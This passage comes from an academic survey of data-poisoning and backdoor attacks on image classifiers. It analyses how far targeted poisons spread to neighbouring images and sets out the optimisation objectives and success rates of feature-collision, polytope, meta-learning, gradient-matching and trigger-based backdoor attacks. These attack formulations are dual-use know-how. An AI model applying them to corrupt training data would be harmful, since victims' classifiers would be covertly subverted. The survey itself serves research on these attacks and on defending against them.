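Feldman argued that an accurate classifier has to memorise. If a training set contains only one picture of some rare bird, the training program cannot determine whether more such birds will appear later, and ignoring all such pictures would lower accuracy. The program cannot distinguish a rare but correctly labelled image from a mislabelled one either, as *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, also stresses. An attacker can exploit this, because a network that readily learns unusual examples will also learn mislabelled ones.

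Feldman's theory also predicts how far the effect spreads. He proved that for certain linear classifiers, the label of a single training image carries over to nearly all of its subpopulation if images in that subpopulation have fairly large inner products with one another and each is almost perpendicular to any combination of training images from other subpopulations. The proof also requires many more features than training images. Under these conditions, mislabeling the only training picture of a rare bird would affect the predictions on other pictures of that bird and on few other images. If the training set has many correctly labeled pictures of the same bird, they outweigh the mislabeled one.

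Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. They also found 1,462 test images for which training on a particular memorised image of the same class raised the chance of a correct label by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had this effect. The training and test images in a pair usually looked alike, and the pairs with the largest effects were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same session.

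To check how narrow these effects were, Feldman and Zhang removed all the CIFAR-100 training images that belonged to strong pairs and retrained. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.54 percentage points, and 2.38 of those points came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. Training images can therefore have effects that fall almost entirely on one or two test images, even when the whole network is trained from scratch. However, this experiment removed correctly labeled images and did not add mislabeled ones. A poison built to overturn the network's existing prediction may need a stronger effect and could change the predictions on more neighbouring images.

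In the worked example, a rare image has a large b and few clean images that counteract a change to its prediction. The attacker can flip that prediction with little poison and little effect on the rest of the class. A typical image shares most of its features with hundreds of others, so the attacker needs more poison, and the predictions on those other images also change unless the poison isolates the few features specific to the target. The choice of target may therefore affect an attack's actual scope as much as the choice of attack does. An average over 100 targets, like the one Suciu and colleagues report, may combine narrow attacks on unusual images with broad ones on typical images.

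The effect of a rare training image is not necessarily narrow. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a network with new combinations of rare features. If so, a wrong label on a rare image might affect predictions on pictures that share only one of its unusual features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how well the field's theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

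### Where the approximation fails

The one-step formula uses gradients at the current parameters, but these gradients change as the parameters do, so errors can add up over many steps. The formula also predicts margins, whereas scope concerns labels. A small error in a predicted margin can lead to the wrong predicted label for an image close to the decision boundary, though not for one far from it.

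A more serious problem is that the features change when the whole network trains. As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang took the features from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on each subset. With this method, only 38 training images had memorisation values above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers, which place an unusual training image close to others of its class. The worked example keeps b fixed, so it leaves this effect out. In a full network, training could move the target away from other images of its class or closer to them, so the real damage could be smaller or larger than the fixed-feature calculation gives.

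*Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports that simplified models, which keep the inner products of the gradients fixed throughout training, are more locally elastic than linear models but far less so than real networks. This gives a reason to expect more locality in real networks than in the simplified models.

The formula for influence functions assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that H has an inverse. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), H has no inverse in modern deep networks, so researchers have to approximate. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared such estimates with the results of removing single training images and training further. For a small network on handwritten digits, the rank correlation reached 0.87, where 1 would mean that the estimates ranked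 the training images by influence perfectly. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining used as a check. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet network a little longer on the same data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68, which could hide the effect of removing one picture in 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these validation procedures and described the cause of the fragility as still unclear.

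Attackers usually insert poisons in groups, which introduces another error into influence estimates. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that standard influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing a set of training examples when a model has many parameters relative to its data, even in logistic regression. An attacker who estimates collateral damage by adding up the influences of individual poisons could therefore underestimate it.

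### Exact derivatives and their limits

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence of training data far more accurately than older methods. It works backwards through every training step to calculate the exact derivative of the final result with respect to the weight of each training image. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by repeatedly training a ResNet-9 network on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% of the images left out. The predicted and actual losses on test images had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for older methods.

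The method works for one training run, with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of images. Even the fully informed attacker of Suciu and colleagues didn't know these. Knowing them would remove one source of error, but a derivative is still only a straight-line approximation. Its accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training set, up to 20%. They removed images at random, whereas an attacker designs poisons to have an unusually large effect.

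The training procedure must also be "smooth", meaning that a small change in an image's weight affects the outcome in a regular way. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not smooth, though a similar one that is can often be found. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies the method at successive points during training, also found that the method's validity depends on the training recipe. Without smoothness, slightly adjusting a poison could change the set of affected images erratically, and the boundary between narrow and broad attacks would be hard to find even if every random choice were known.

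Another obstacle is that each test image needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as long as training the network. Covering CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take as much computing as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs. An attacker who has already chosen a set of poisons can test them with far less computing by training one copy of the classifier. The derivatives are more useful for choosing among many possible poisons, because one calculation gives the effect of every training image on a given test image. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to estimate the derivatives for many test images at once.

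A real attacker rarely controls the random choices in the victim's training, and a poison's average effect over possible runs can be misleading. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) identified training examples that drastically change the spread of outcomes across runs without necessarily changing the mean. Suppose a neighbour starts with a margin of 1, and a poison lowers that margin by 2 in half of all runs and raises it by 2 in the other half. The poison's average effect is zero, but the neighbour gets the wrong label in half the runs.

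## Experiments that aim at a single image

An attack on one image can stay narrow if the poisons change the target's margin much more than its neighbours' margins. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published several attacks that change the target's margin in different ways. In all but the earliest, the attacker minimises an objective that depends on the target but has no term for its neighbours. Only the clean training images keep the neighbours' predicted labels from changing.

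### Mislabeled copies of the target

The simplest method uses mislabeled training examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, proposed an "input-instance-key" attack on face recognition. The attacker picks one photograph as the key and adds slightly noisy copies of it to the training data under another person's name. The trained system should then give that name to the photograph and to near-identical versions of it. The obvious bystanders are photographs of other people and other photographs of the person in the key. Shafahi and colleagues write that the paper's attacks used about 50 training examples to make a classifier fail on special test images, but they mention no test on bystanders.

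Clean-label attackers instead look for correctly labeled pictures that have a similar effect on the network. The two approaches are closely related. Geiping and colleagues note that in their own method, the best poison would be a copy of the target if there were no limit on how much the attacker could alter a picture.

### Feature collision

The attacker in *Poison Frogs* starts from a base image x_b, which already has the adversarial label, and looks for a poison x_p that resembles the base in its pixels and the target x_t in its features:

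$$x_p = \arg\min_x\ \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the target in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the base image, so that a human gives it the base image's label, and β balances the two terms. When the victim's model learns to classify the poison as labeled, the decision boundary should shift so that the poison and the nearby target both fall on the base class's side.

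Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, in which the victim retrains only the last layer. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, each time adding one poison image to a training set of 1,800 clean images. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's single-image version.

Test accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 points in the worst run. Overall accuracy is a useful guide to the attack's scope here because the clean classifier mislabeled only five or six of the 1,099 images, so new correct answers could offset very few new errors. The worst run had a net loss of about four images, so the poison can have caused at most about ten new errors, including the target. By that measure, the attack's effect was close to instance-targeted, even though it turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees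 on average.

The task probably helped. The last layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, enough to fit one unusual image without misclassifying any of the others. Dogs and fish are also easy to tell apart, so few test images would have been close to the boundary. We can't safely assume either condition for a classifier like the one Suciu and colleagues attacked, which mislabeled 22% of its test images before any poisoning.

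The method worked much less well when the victim retrained every layer. Shafahi and colleagues took a small network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for ten more epochs, or passes through the data, with one poisoned frog among the clean images. Retraining changed the earlier layers, which moved the poison back among the frogs in feature space, while the target airplane stayed with the airplanes. To keep poison and target together, the researchers blended the target into each base image at 30% opacity and used many different base images.

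With 50 such poisons, about 60% of attacks on birds got the bird labeled "dog". Attacks meant to get airplanes labeled "frog" succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% of the time for the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. This fits the theory that unusual images are easier to move. The boundary now turned by only a fraction of a degree, because the network moved the target across it instead. Other airplanes with similar features could have moved too, but Shafahi and colleagues report this network's test accuracy only before poisoning (74.5%).

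### Surrounding the target in feature space

Feature collision requires the attacker to know the victim's feature extractor, since a poison that lies next to the target in one network's feature space may lie far from it in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) relaxes this requirement with Convex Polytope, an attack in which the poisons surround the target instead of coinciding with it.

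The idea depends on a property of linear classifiers. The region to which such a classifier gives one label is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. If the classifier gives all the poisons the label "ship", it must also give that label to any weighted average of them. Zhu and colleagues proved that the converse holds too: every linear classifier that labels the poisons "ship" will label the target "ship" only if the target's features are such an average. The attacker therefore solves

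$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_{ij}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_{ij}\,\varphi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_i(x_t)\|^2},\qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j}c_{ij}=1,$$

where x_1 to x_k are the poisons, each within a fixed pixel distance of its base image, and φ_1 to φ_m are the feature extractors of m surrogate models. The weights c may differ between surrogates, so the target only has to lie somewhere among the poisons in each one.

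The guarantee applies to every image whose features lie among the poisons, not only to the target. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage, since it allows the poisons to change labels "on a much larger region of space". In practice, hardly any other image will lie exactly inside the region the poisons enclose, because five poisons span at most four dimensions and feature spaces have hundreds. The images at risk are those close to this region, and there is more space near it than near a single point. That extra space lets the attack tolerate differences between the surrogates and the victim's network, but it also makes other nearby images more likely to be misclassified.

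The victim adapted a trained network using 500 CIFAR-10 images, of which five were poisoned ships. Each of 50 frog images served as a target. When the victim kept the features fixed, the attack's success rate was near or above 50% for most of the eight victim networks, while feature collision did not exceed 50% on any of them. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack almost always failed unless the attacker surrounded the target at several layers at once. That version succeeded more than 60% of the time on network designs that were among the attacker's surrogates. Zhu and colleagues found little change in accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but they did not report accuracy on the other frogs.

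Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this objective. Once the target is just inside the polytope, nothing pushes it further in, and a small difference in the victim's network can leave it outside. Their remedy was to fix every weight at 1/k, which places the target at the centre of the poisons:

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\varphi_i(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varphi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\varphi_i(x_t)\|^2}.$$

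This also removed the slowest part of the calculation. The best version of the new attack raised the average success rate by about 27 percentage points when the victim retrained every layer and by about 8 points when the features were fixed.

Aghakhani and colleagues report accuracies for a shortened version of the fixed-feature attack. With five poisons and a pixel limit so tight that only 4.5% of attacks worked, the victims' accuracy on CIFAR-10's test set averaged 92.01%. With the usual limit, success rose to 42.5% and accuracy fell to 91.76%, a difference of 25 correct answers in 10,000. If only the successful attacks lowered accuracy, each one caused about 60 extra errors. Even if all 60 errors were on frogs, accuracy on frogs would fall by only 6 points. These figures make damage to most of the class unlikely, but they are consistent with an effect on several dozen similar frogs.

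Accuracy also fell slightly as the number of poisons increased, from 91.92% with three to 91.60% with ten, while the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 58%. When attacks failed, Aghakhani and colleagues usually found clean frogs in the training set that were very close to the target. These kept the network classifying the target as a frog, and in most such cases it even classified some of the poisoned ships as frogs.

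### Simulating the victim's training

The methods so far choose where the poisons should lie in feature space and rely on training to do the rest. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, went back to the two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses poisons by their effect on the trained network. Following the whole training process would mean differentiating through about 100,000 steps. Huang and colleagues looked only two steps ahead:

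$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta_1),$$

$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}L_{adv}(x_t,y_{adv};\theta_2).$$

X_c and X_p are the clean and poisoned training images, L_train is the ordinary training loss, and L_adv is low when the network gives the target its adversarial label. The first line simulates two training steps of size α on a surrogate. The second changes the poisons' pixels, at a rate β, to lower L_adv after those two steps. No single pair of steps has to change the target's label, because small changes in the same direction add up during training.

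Poisons designed on one surrogate at one stage of training worked only for that network at that stage. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged over 24 surrogates at different stages and periodically restarted each from new random parameters. Looking one training step ahead gave weaker poisons, but two to nine steps worked about equally well.

MetaPoison compares its method with feature collision under the conditions that Shafahi and colleagues used, where the victim continues to train an already trained network. The new method reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images. It also worked when the victim started from random parameters, which no earlier clean-label attack had done. With 1% of the training set poisoned, success ranged from 40% to 90% across the networks and class pairs tested. For birds that the attacker wanted labeled as dogs, it was 72% on a ResNet20,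 a 20-layer network. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of attempts succeeded against Google's AutoML service, which trains a classifier by an undisclosed method.

Huang and colleagues again offer overall accuracy as evidence about other images. They trained 72 networks at each of three poison budgets (none, 0.5% and 5%) and could not tell the accuracy curves apart. They saw a noticeable loss of accuracy only at a budget of 10%. However, a shift of half a percentage point, or 50 test images, could easily go unnoticed among so many overlapping curves.

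Huang and colleagues also plotted features from one successful attack with 50 poisons. As training separated the two classes, the target bird's features moved steadily over to those of the dogs. The plot also shows other images from the target's class, which is rare in this literature, and it suggests that the birds as a group stayed where they were. But it covers only one attack, reduced to two dimensions, and Huang and colleagues did not count the birds that moved to the dogs' side.

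In a variant that Huang and colleagues call self-concealment, the poisons come from the target's own class, and the attack succeeds if the target gets any wrong label. With a 10% budget, the success rate was 100% for birds and 95% for airplanes. On CIFAR-10, 10% of the training set is 5,000 images, as many as there are in one class, so an attacker could alter every training picture of a bird to hide one bird. A count of the other birds misclassified would be more useful here than for any other single-image attack in this section, but Huang and colleagues report only the labels of the targets.

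### Matching gradients

The attack in *Witches' Brew* reaches the same goal with far less computing. Its reasoning begins with the mislabeled copy: if the target were in the training set under its adversarial label, each step on it would follow a particular gradient. The attacker chooses changes Δ to P training images so that their combined gradient points the same way:

$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta\ell(F_\theta(x_t),y^{adv}),\ \sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\ell(F_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)\big\rangle}{\big\|\nabla_\theta\ell(F_\theta(x_t),y^{adv})\big\|\cdot\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\ell(F_\theta(x_i+\Delta_i),y_i)\big\|}.$$

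The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so 𝓑 is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The attacker needs only one trained surrogate, whose parameters θ stay fixed throughout.

Geiping and colleagues proved that ordinary training also lowers the adversarial loss if the gradient of the whole training loss stays within 90 degrees of the target's adversarial gradient and the steps are small enough. The attacker arranges this alignment for one set of parameters and has to hope that it persists as training changes them. In a poisoned ResNet-18, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, whereas in a clean one it turned negative after the early epochs. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment only for the target. Measuring it for other images in the target's class would have indicated whether training was pushing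 those images towards the adversarial label.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training images was enough for 80% success. All the poisons come from the class whose label the target is meant to receive, and a class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so the attacker altered roughly half the training images in that class.

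Geiping and colleagues tested side effects more carefully than the earlier papers, though only on CIFAR-10. For seven versions of the attack, they compared clean and poisoned accuracy on images other than the targets. The change ranged from a gain of 0.04 points to a loss of 0.24, and the average was a loss of about 0.1. They attribute the small effect to the small budget and to poisons that match only the target's gradient. The PDR, the measure Suciu and colleagues used, is about 0.999, compared with 0.97 for StingRay.

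A loss of 0.1 points means ten fewer correct answers in 10,000. Even if all ten images belonged to the target's class, that class would lose only one point, so these results are very hard to reconcile with an attack that mislabels much of the class. They are consistent with an attack that always changes the labels of the target's ten nearest neighbours. They are also consistent with an attack that affects only the target, because the standard errors of the individual accuracies range from 0.03 to 0.11 points.

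### How much depends on the training regime

Researchers tested these attacks on different networks, with different numbers of poisoned images and different pixel limits, so their success rates are hard to compare. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark that poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 colour scale. In the fixed-feature tests, the victim retrained the last layer on 2,500 images. They did not test MetaPoison.

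| Attack | Fixed features, known network | Fixed features, unknown network | From scratch, ResNet-18 | From scratch, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 45% | 32% |

The first three columns are for CIFAR-10. The three attacks that place poisons in feature space did best when that space was fixed and known, and almost never worked on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Gradient matching succeeded in 45 of 100 attempts on the ResNet-18, but in only 8 of 100 on VGG11, an older design that differs from the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues partly overcame this by using surrogates of all three designs in the test, which raised success on VGG11 to 35%.

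The results on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, do not fit the pattern. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%) there, against 8 of 25 for gradient matching, although it was designed for adapting trained networks. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The 44% success rate is harder to dismiss, and it shows that feature-space attacks can evidently survive training from scratch in some conditions.

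Smaller changes to the experimental setup can also lower the success rate. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced feature collision in nearly its original setting, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The rate fell to 51% when they trained the network in the more usual way, with random crops and flips and a different optimiser. It fell to 4% when they replaced the small network with a ResNet-18.

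The training method can affect which other images are misclassified, as well as whether the attack succeeds. With fixed features, a successful attack moves the decision boundary. Full retraining can instead move the target image in feature space, and there is no reason to expect this to affect the same neighbouring images. The dog-and-fish attack changed almost no predictions besides its target's, but this is poor evidence that attacks on networks trained from scratch would be as narrow. The benchmark doesn't help answer this, because Schwarzschild and colleagues scored each attack only by the label the network gave its target.

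All these results date from 2021 or earlier, so the table may not show how the methods rank against current classifiers. Huang and colleagues looked only two steps ahead because following a deep network's entire training was impractical. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom reduced this obstacle by computing exact derivatives through the entire training of a small network. However, they computed derivatives for the weight given to each training image, not for its pixels. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's random choices would also still risk fitting poisons to one training run that fail on the next, as Huang and colleagues found with a single surrogate.

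### Evidence from the target's nearest neighbours

Shafahi, Zhu, Huang, Geiping and their colleagues all say their attacks leave other images unaffected, and all cite overall accuracy as support. None of the four papers reports how many other images in the target's class changed label. Two experiments did record the labels of images very close to the target, but only to test whether an attack designed around one photograph would still work if the object looked slightly different.

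Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped each target image left to right after training and checked whether it still received the adversarial label. Success fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for Convex Polytope. They took this as a sign that the attacks threaten physical objects less than earlier papers had suggested. The results also show that a poison's scope can be so narrow that it fails on a mirror image of its target, although Convex Polytope quite often succeeded on flipped images it was not designed for.

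The difference between the two attacks fits the idea that surrounding the target affects a larger region than colliding with it, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. The victim of feature collision retrained all its layers on 50 poisons that contained a faint, unflipped copy of the target, while the victim of Convex Polytope retrained only its last layer on five poisons. Neither network had seen flipped images in training. Networks that have seen them tend to treat an image and its mirror image alike, so the effect might carry over more often in those networks.

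Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of cars taken every few degrees through a full rotation, mainly to show that poisons designed around several views work better than poisons designed around one. With fixed features and five-view poisons, the classifier gave the adversarial label to about 50% of the views the attacker had not used, over 16 points more than with single-view poisons. An attack aimed at one photograph therefore also changed the label of roughly a third of the other photographs of the same car, on average. That average includes attacks that failed altogether, so the share was probably higher when the attack worked. Aghakhani and colleagues count the extra mislabeled images as successes because their attacker wants the car mislabeled from any angle, but these would be unintended errors for an attacker targeting only one photograph.

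## Experiments that aim at a whole class

An attacker who wants to damage a whole class has to decide which images the classifier should mislabel and which wrong labels it should give them. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong label, so the attacker only chooses the images. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended poisoning to problems with more classes and distinguished error-generic poisoning, where any wrong label will do, from error-specific poisoning, where the attacker chooses the wrong label.

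### Choosing the wrong label

The two kinds of attack have different objectives:

$$\text{error-generic: } \max_{P}\, L(V,\theta(P)), \qquad \text{error-specific: } \min_{P}\, L(V',\theta(P)).$$

P is the set of poisons, and θ(P) denotes the parameters after training on the clean data and P. V is a set of clean images with correct labels. V′ contains the same images with the labels the attacker wants the classifier to give them. An attacker can protect a class by keeping its correct labels in V′. If V′ leaves that class out, the objective does not penalize damage to it.

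Muñoz-González and colleagues tested both kinds on MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, using a linear classifier trained on 1,000 images. Sixty error-generic poisons almost doubled the error rate and affected all ten digits similarly, although 5s were somewhat more vulnerable. In the error-specific test, the attacker wanted 8s to be classified as 3s, so V′ contained only 8s labeled "3". Forty poisons raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and the classifier labeled most of the 8s as 3s. Errors on 3s also rose slightly.

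The attack did not seriously damage classification of the other eight digits, even though its objective included nothing to protect them. This is probably partly because every poison began as a copy of a 3 or an 8 with its label swapped, and so had little in common with a 1 or a 7.

The researchers designed the poisons by working backwards through training, recomputing each earlier set of parameters instead of storing them all. This made attacks on small neural networks practical. A spam filter with ten hidden neurons reached an error rate of up to 25% when the attacker controlled about 15% of its training data. In a test on telling three digits apart, ten poisons among 1,000 images raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3% but had no significant effect on a convolutional network with over 450,000 parameters. With so few poisons, the result doesn't show that deep networks resist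 class-level poisoning in general.

### Sending everything to one class

Zhao and Lao achieved class-level effects on deep networks, but under conditions that favour the attacker. The victim takes a trained network and continues training all its layers on a small new dataset, up to half of which is poisoned.

In the supplanter attack, the attacker makes poisons by giving ordinary "seed" images the supplanter's label and using gradients to change the class features they display. By the one-step formula from the theory section, this attack needs poisons whose gradients overlap with those of images from many classes. An attack on one victim class needs strong overlap with that class and little with the others.

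A single poisoned image can make a network assign most inputs to one class. Zhao and Lao took a small network that classified 99% of MNIST digits correctly and trained it further with one altered picture of a 6 labeled "4". The error rate rose to 85.5%, and the network classified about 86% of the test images as 4s. A baseline attack with the same seed and label produced an error rate of only 19%. On CIFAR-10, the single-poison attack raised the error rate to 79% on average across labels, compared with 27% for the baseline.

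These are extreme cases of the danger Suciu and colleagues described, that large training steps on poison make an attack indiscriminate. At a lower learning rate, one poison produced an error rate of 54.8% and sent only 23% of images to the supplanter. Adding 500 copies of the same poison weakened the attack, lowering those figures to 41.1% and 16.5%. Zhao and Lao concluded that the poisons need to be diverse.

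The attack worked again at a low learning rate when it used many different poisons. When half of 500 training images were poisoned, the CIFAR-10 network classified 77% of test images as the supplanter class. Without an attack, the figure would be about 10%, because one test image in ten belongs to that class. The effect was weaker with 1,000 training images (57%) and almost absent with 100 (15%).

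### Damaging one class and sparing the rest

The victim-class attack does damage closer to what someone might mistake for a side effect of a single-image attack. Zhao and Lao chose trucks as the victim class and measured the change-from-target rate for all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their percentages are shares of the images that the clean network had labeled correctly. That number was 874 out of 1,000 for trucks, and the total across the ten classes matches the network's reported accuracy of 81.05%. The table uses these counts to convert the rates into numbers of images and calculate the PDR for attacks that used 1,000 training images at the same learning rate.

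| Attack | Poisoned share | Correct trucks lost | Net change in the other nine classes | Worst-hit other class | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 50% | 161 (18%) | 938 lost | Deer, 33% | 0.86 |
| Baseline B | 50% | 70 (8%) | 42 gained | Dogs, 3% | 0.997 |
| Zhao and Lao | 50% | 447 (51%) | 22 lost | Deer, 5% | 0.94 |
| Zhao and Lao | 30% | 250 (29%) | 8 gained | Deer, 6% | 0.97 |

Baseline A was meant to lower accuracy on trucks but lowered it proportionally more on deer, dogs and frogs. Baseline B spared the other classes but barely affected trucks. An attacker who wants to confine the damage to one class therefore has to include the other classes in the objective and find poisons that satisfy both parts. Zhao and Lao largely managed this. With half the data poisoned, the network lost more than half of its correct truck labels, but only 22 of its 7,231 correct labels in the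 other nine classes.

Predictions for spared classes still changed. In the same run, the network correctly labeled 61 more airplanes and 41 fewer deer than before, and these changes largely cancel in the total. The rates are also net figures, so they don't show how many individual predictions changed within each class.

The PDR in the last row matches the 0.97 that Suciu and colleagues found for attacks on single images. The networks and training conditions were different, so the match does not mean that StingRay did similar damage to one class. But the last row is a real example of what had so far been shown only by arithmetic, that an attack can eliminate more than a quarter of a class's correct labels and still have a PDR of 0.97.

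At a learning rate ten times higher, the network lost 66% of its correct truck labels, and no other class lost more than about 3%. Baseline B also became effective, with a 41% loss on trucks. The advantage of the more elaborate attack therefore depends on how the victim trains. That attack also needs to poison a large share of the training data. Even with half the data poisoned, the loss on trucks was only 24% when the victim trained on 500 images and 5% with 100.

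The attacks in *Witches' Brew* and *MetaPoison* succeeded against single targets with about 1% of the data poisoned. Huang and colleagues also varied the attack's scope by trying a class-wide version of MetaPoison.

### Reaching a class through a trigger

A backdoor attack can target a whole class while the model still classifies that class's ordinary images correctly. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) distinguishes two versions. In a one-to-one attack, the attacker adds a trigger to training images from one source class and labels them as another class. In a many-to-one attack, the triggered images come from every class except the one they are labeled as. The attack can affect a whole class because the attacker can add the trigger to almost any source-class image after training, though a trigger can also affect classes the attacker did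 not intend to target.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analysed this separation in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has a source class and a target class, each a cloud of points with Gaussian noise around its mean. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class's training points, shifts them by a trigger of strength α in a direction v, and gives them the target class's label. The classifier is a single artificial neuron,

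$$f(x)=w\cdot x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2+c,$$

which assigns x to the source class if f(x) is positive and to the target class if it is negative. The squared term measures how far x lies from the origin along a direction u. Without poison, training sets β to zero. With poison, and with u aligned to the trigger, β becomes negative. The squared term then pushes points with a large trigger component towards the target class and has little effect on clean points, whose trigger component is small.

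If the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and the attacker uses little poison but a strong trigger, the attack success rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varrho}{4+\varrho}\right),\qquad \varrho=\pi(\alpha T)^4.$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. S is the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between the classes, in units of the noise, and T is the size of the trigger direction in the same units. For S = 1.5, a clean classifier is right 93.3% of the time. The attack's success rate equals the ordinary error rate, 6.7%, when ϱ is 0. It rises to 63% when ϱ is 4 and cannot exceed 98.5%, however strong the trigger. Because α is raised to the fourth power, an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger only about three times as strong, rather than the ten times required without the squared term.

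Seddik and Seddik proved that overall clean accuracy, averaged over the two classes, does not change to first order in π. The poison shifts the margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts, so one class's losses cancel the other's gains. With S = 1.5 and 5% of the source class poisoned, their formulas give a loss of about 1.4 percentage points for clean source images and an equal gain for target images. Per-class accuracy could therefore show a small effect that cancels out in overall accuracy.

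They also simulated attacks on Gaussian points drawn with the means and covariances of image datasets, rather than on the photographs themselves. For CIFAR-10 ships and birds, poisoning 1% of the source class with a trigger of strength 3 gave a 97% success rate. Clean accuracy stayed at 71% or 72% in all nine combinations of poison fraction and trigger strength. Because the data were Gaussian, the simulations test the formulas more directly than they test attacks on real classifiers.

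### A different trigger for every image

Some backdoor attacks are class-targeted even though they use a different trigger for each image, which may make them sound instance-targeted. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, train a generator that produces a faint pattern for each image, changing each pixel value by at most 4 on the 0–255 scale. Because all the poisons carry the same adversarial label and the generator can make a trigger for any new image, the attacker can use it on every image from every other class. They therefore measure success on triggered test images from all classes except the target class.

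Their theory gives a more general reason why clean images can keep their labels. Suppose the victim's network learns the true probabilities in the poisoned data. Its probability for the adversarial label t at an image x is then

$$P(t\mid x)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,q_t(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x)+\rho\,\tilde p(x)}.$$

Here ρ is the poisoned share of the training set, p(x) and p̃(x) are the densities of clean and triggered images at x, and q_t(x) is the probability that a clean classifier would assign to t. The poison has almost no effect where clean images are common, because p(x) dominates, but it determines the label where they are rare. If ρ is 1% and q_t(x) is 0, triggered images must be 99 times as dense as clean ones at x to raise the probability of t to one half.

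Wang and colleagues therefore train the generator to move triggered images into regions with few clean images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the network gave every triggered test image the adversarial label, and its clean accuracy was 90.6%. After the defender fine-tuned the network on a small clean dataset with a method designed to remove backdoors, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, while none of the six rival attacks exceeded 9%. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that clean training images provide little correction in regions where they rarely occur.

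### Absorbing an undeclared class

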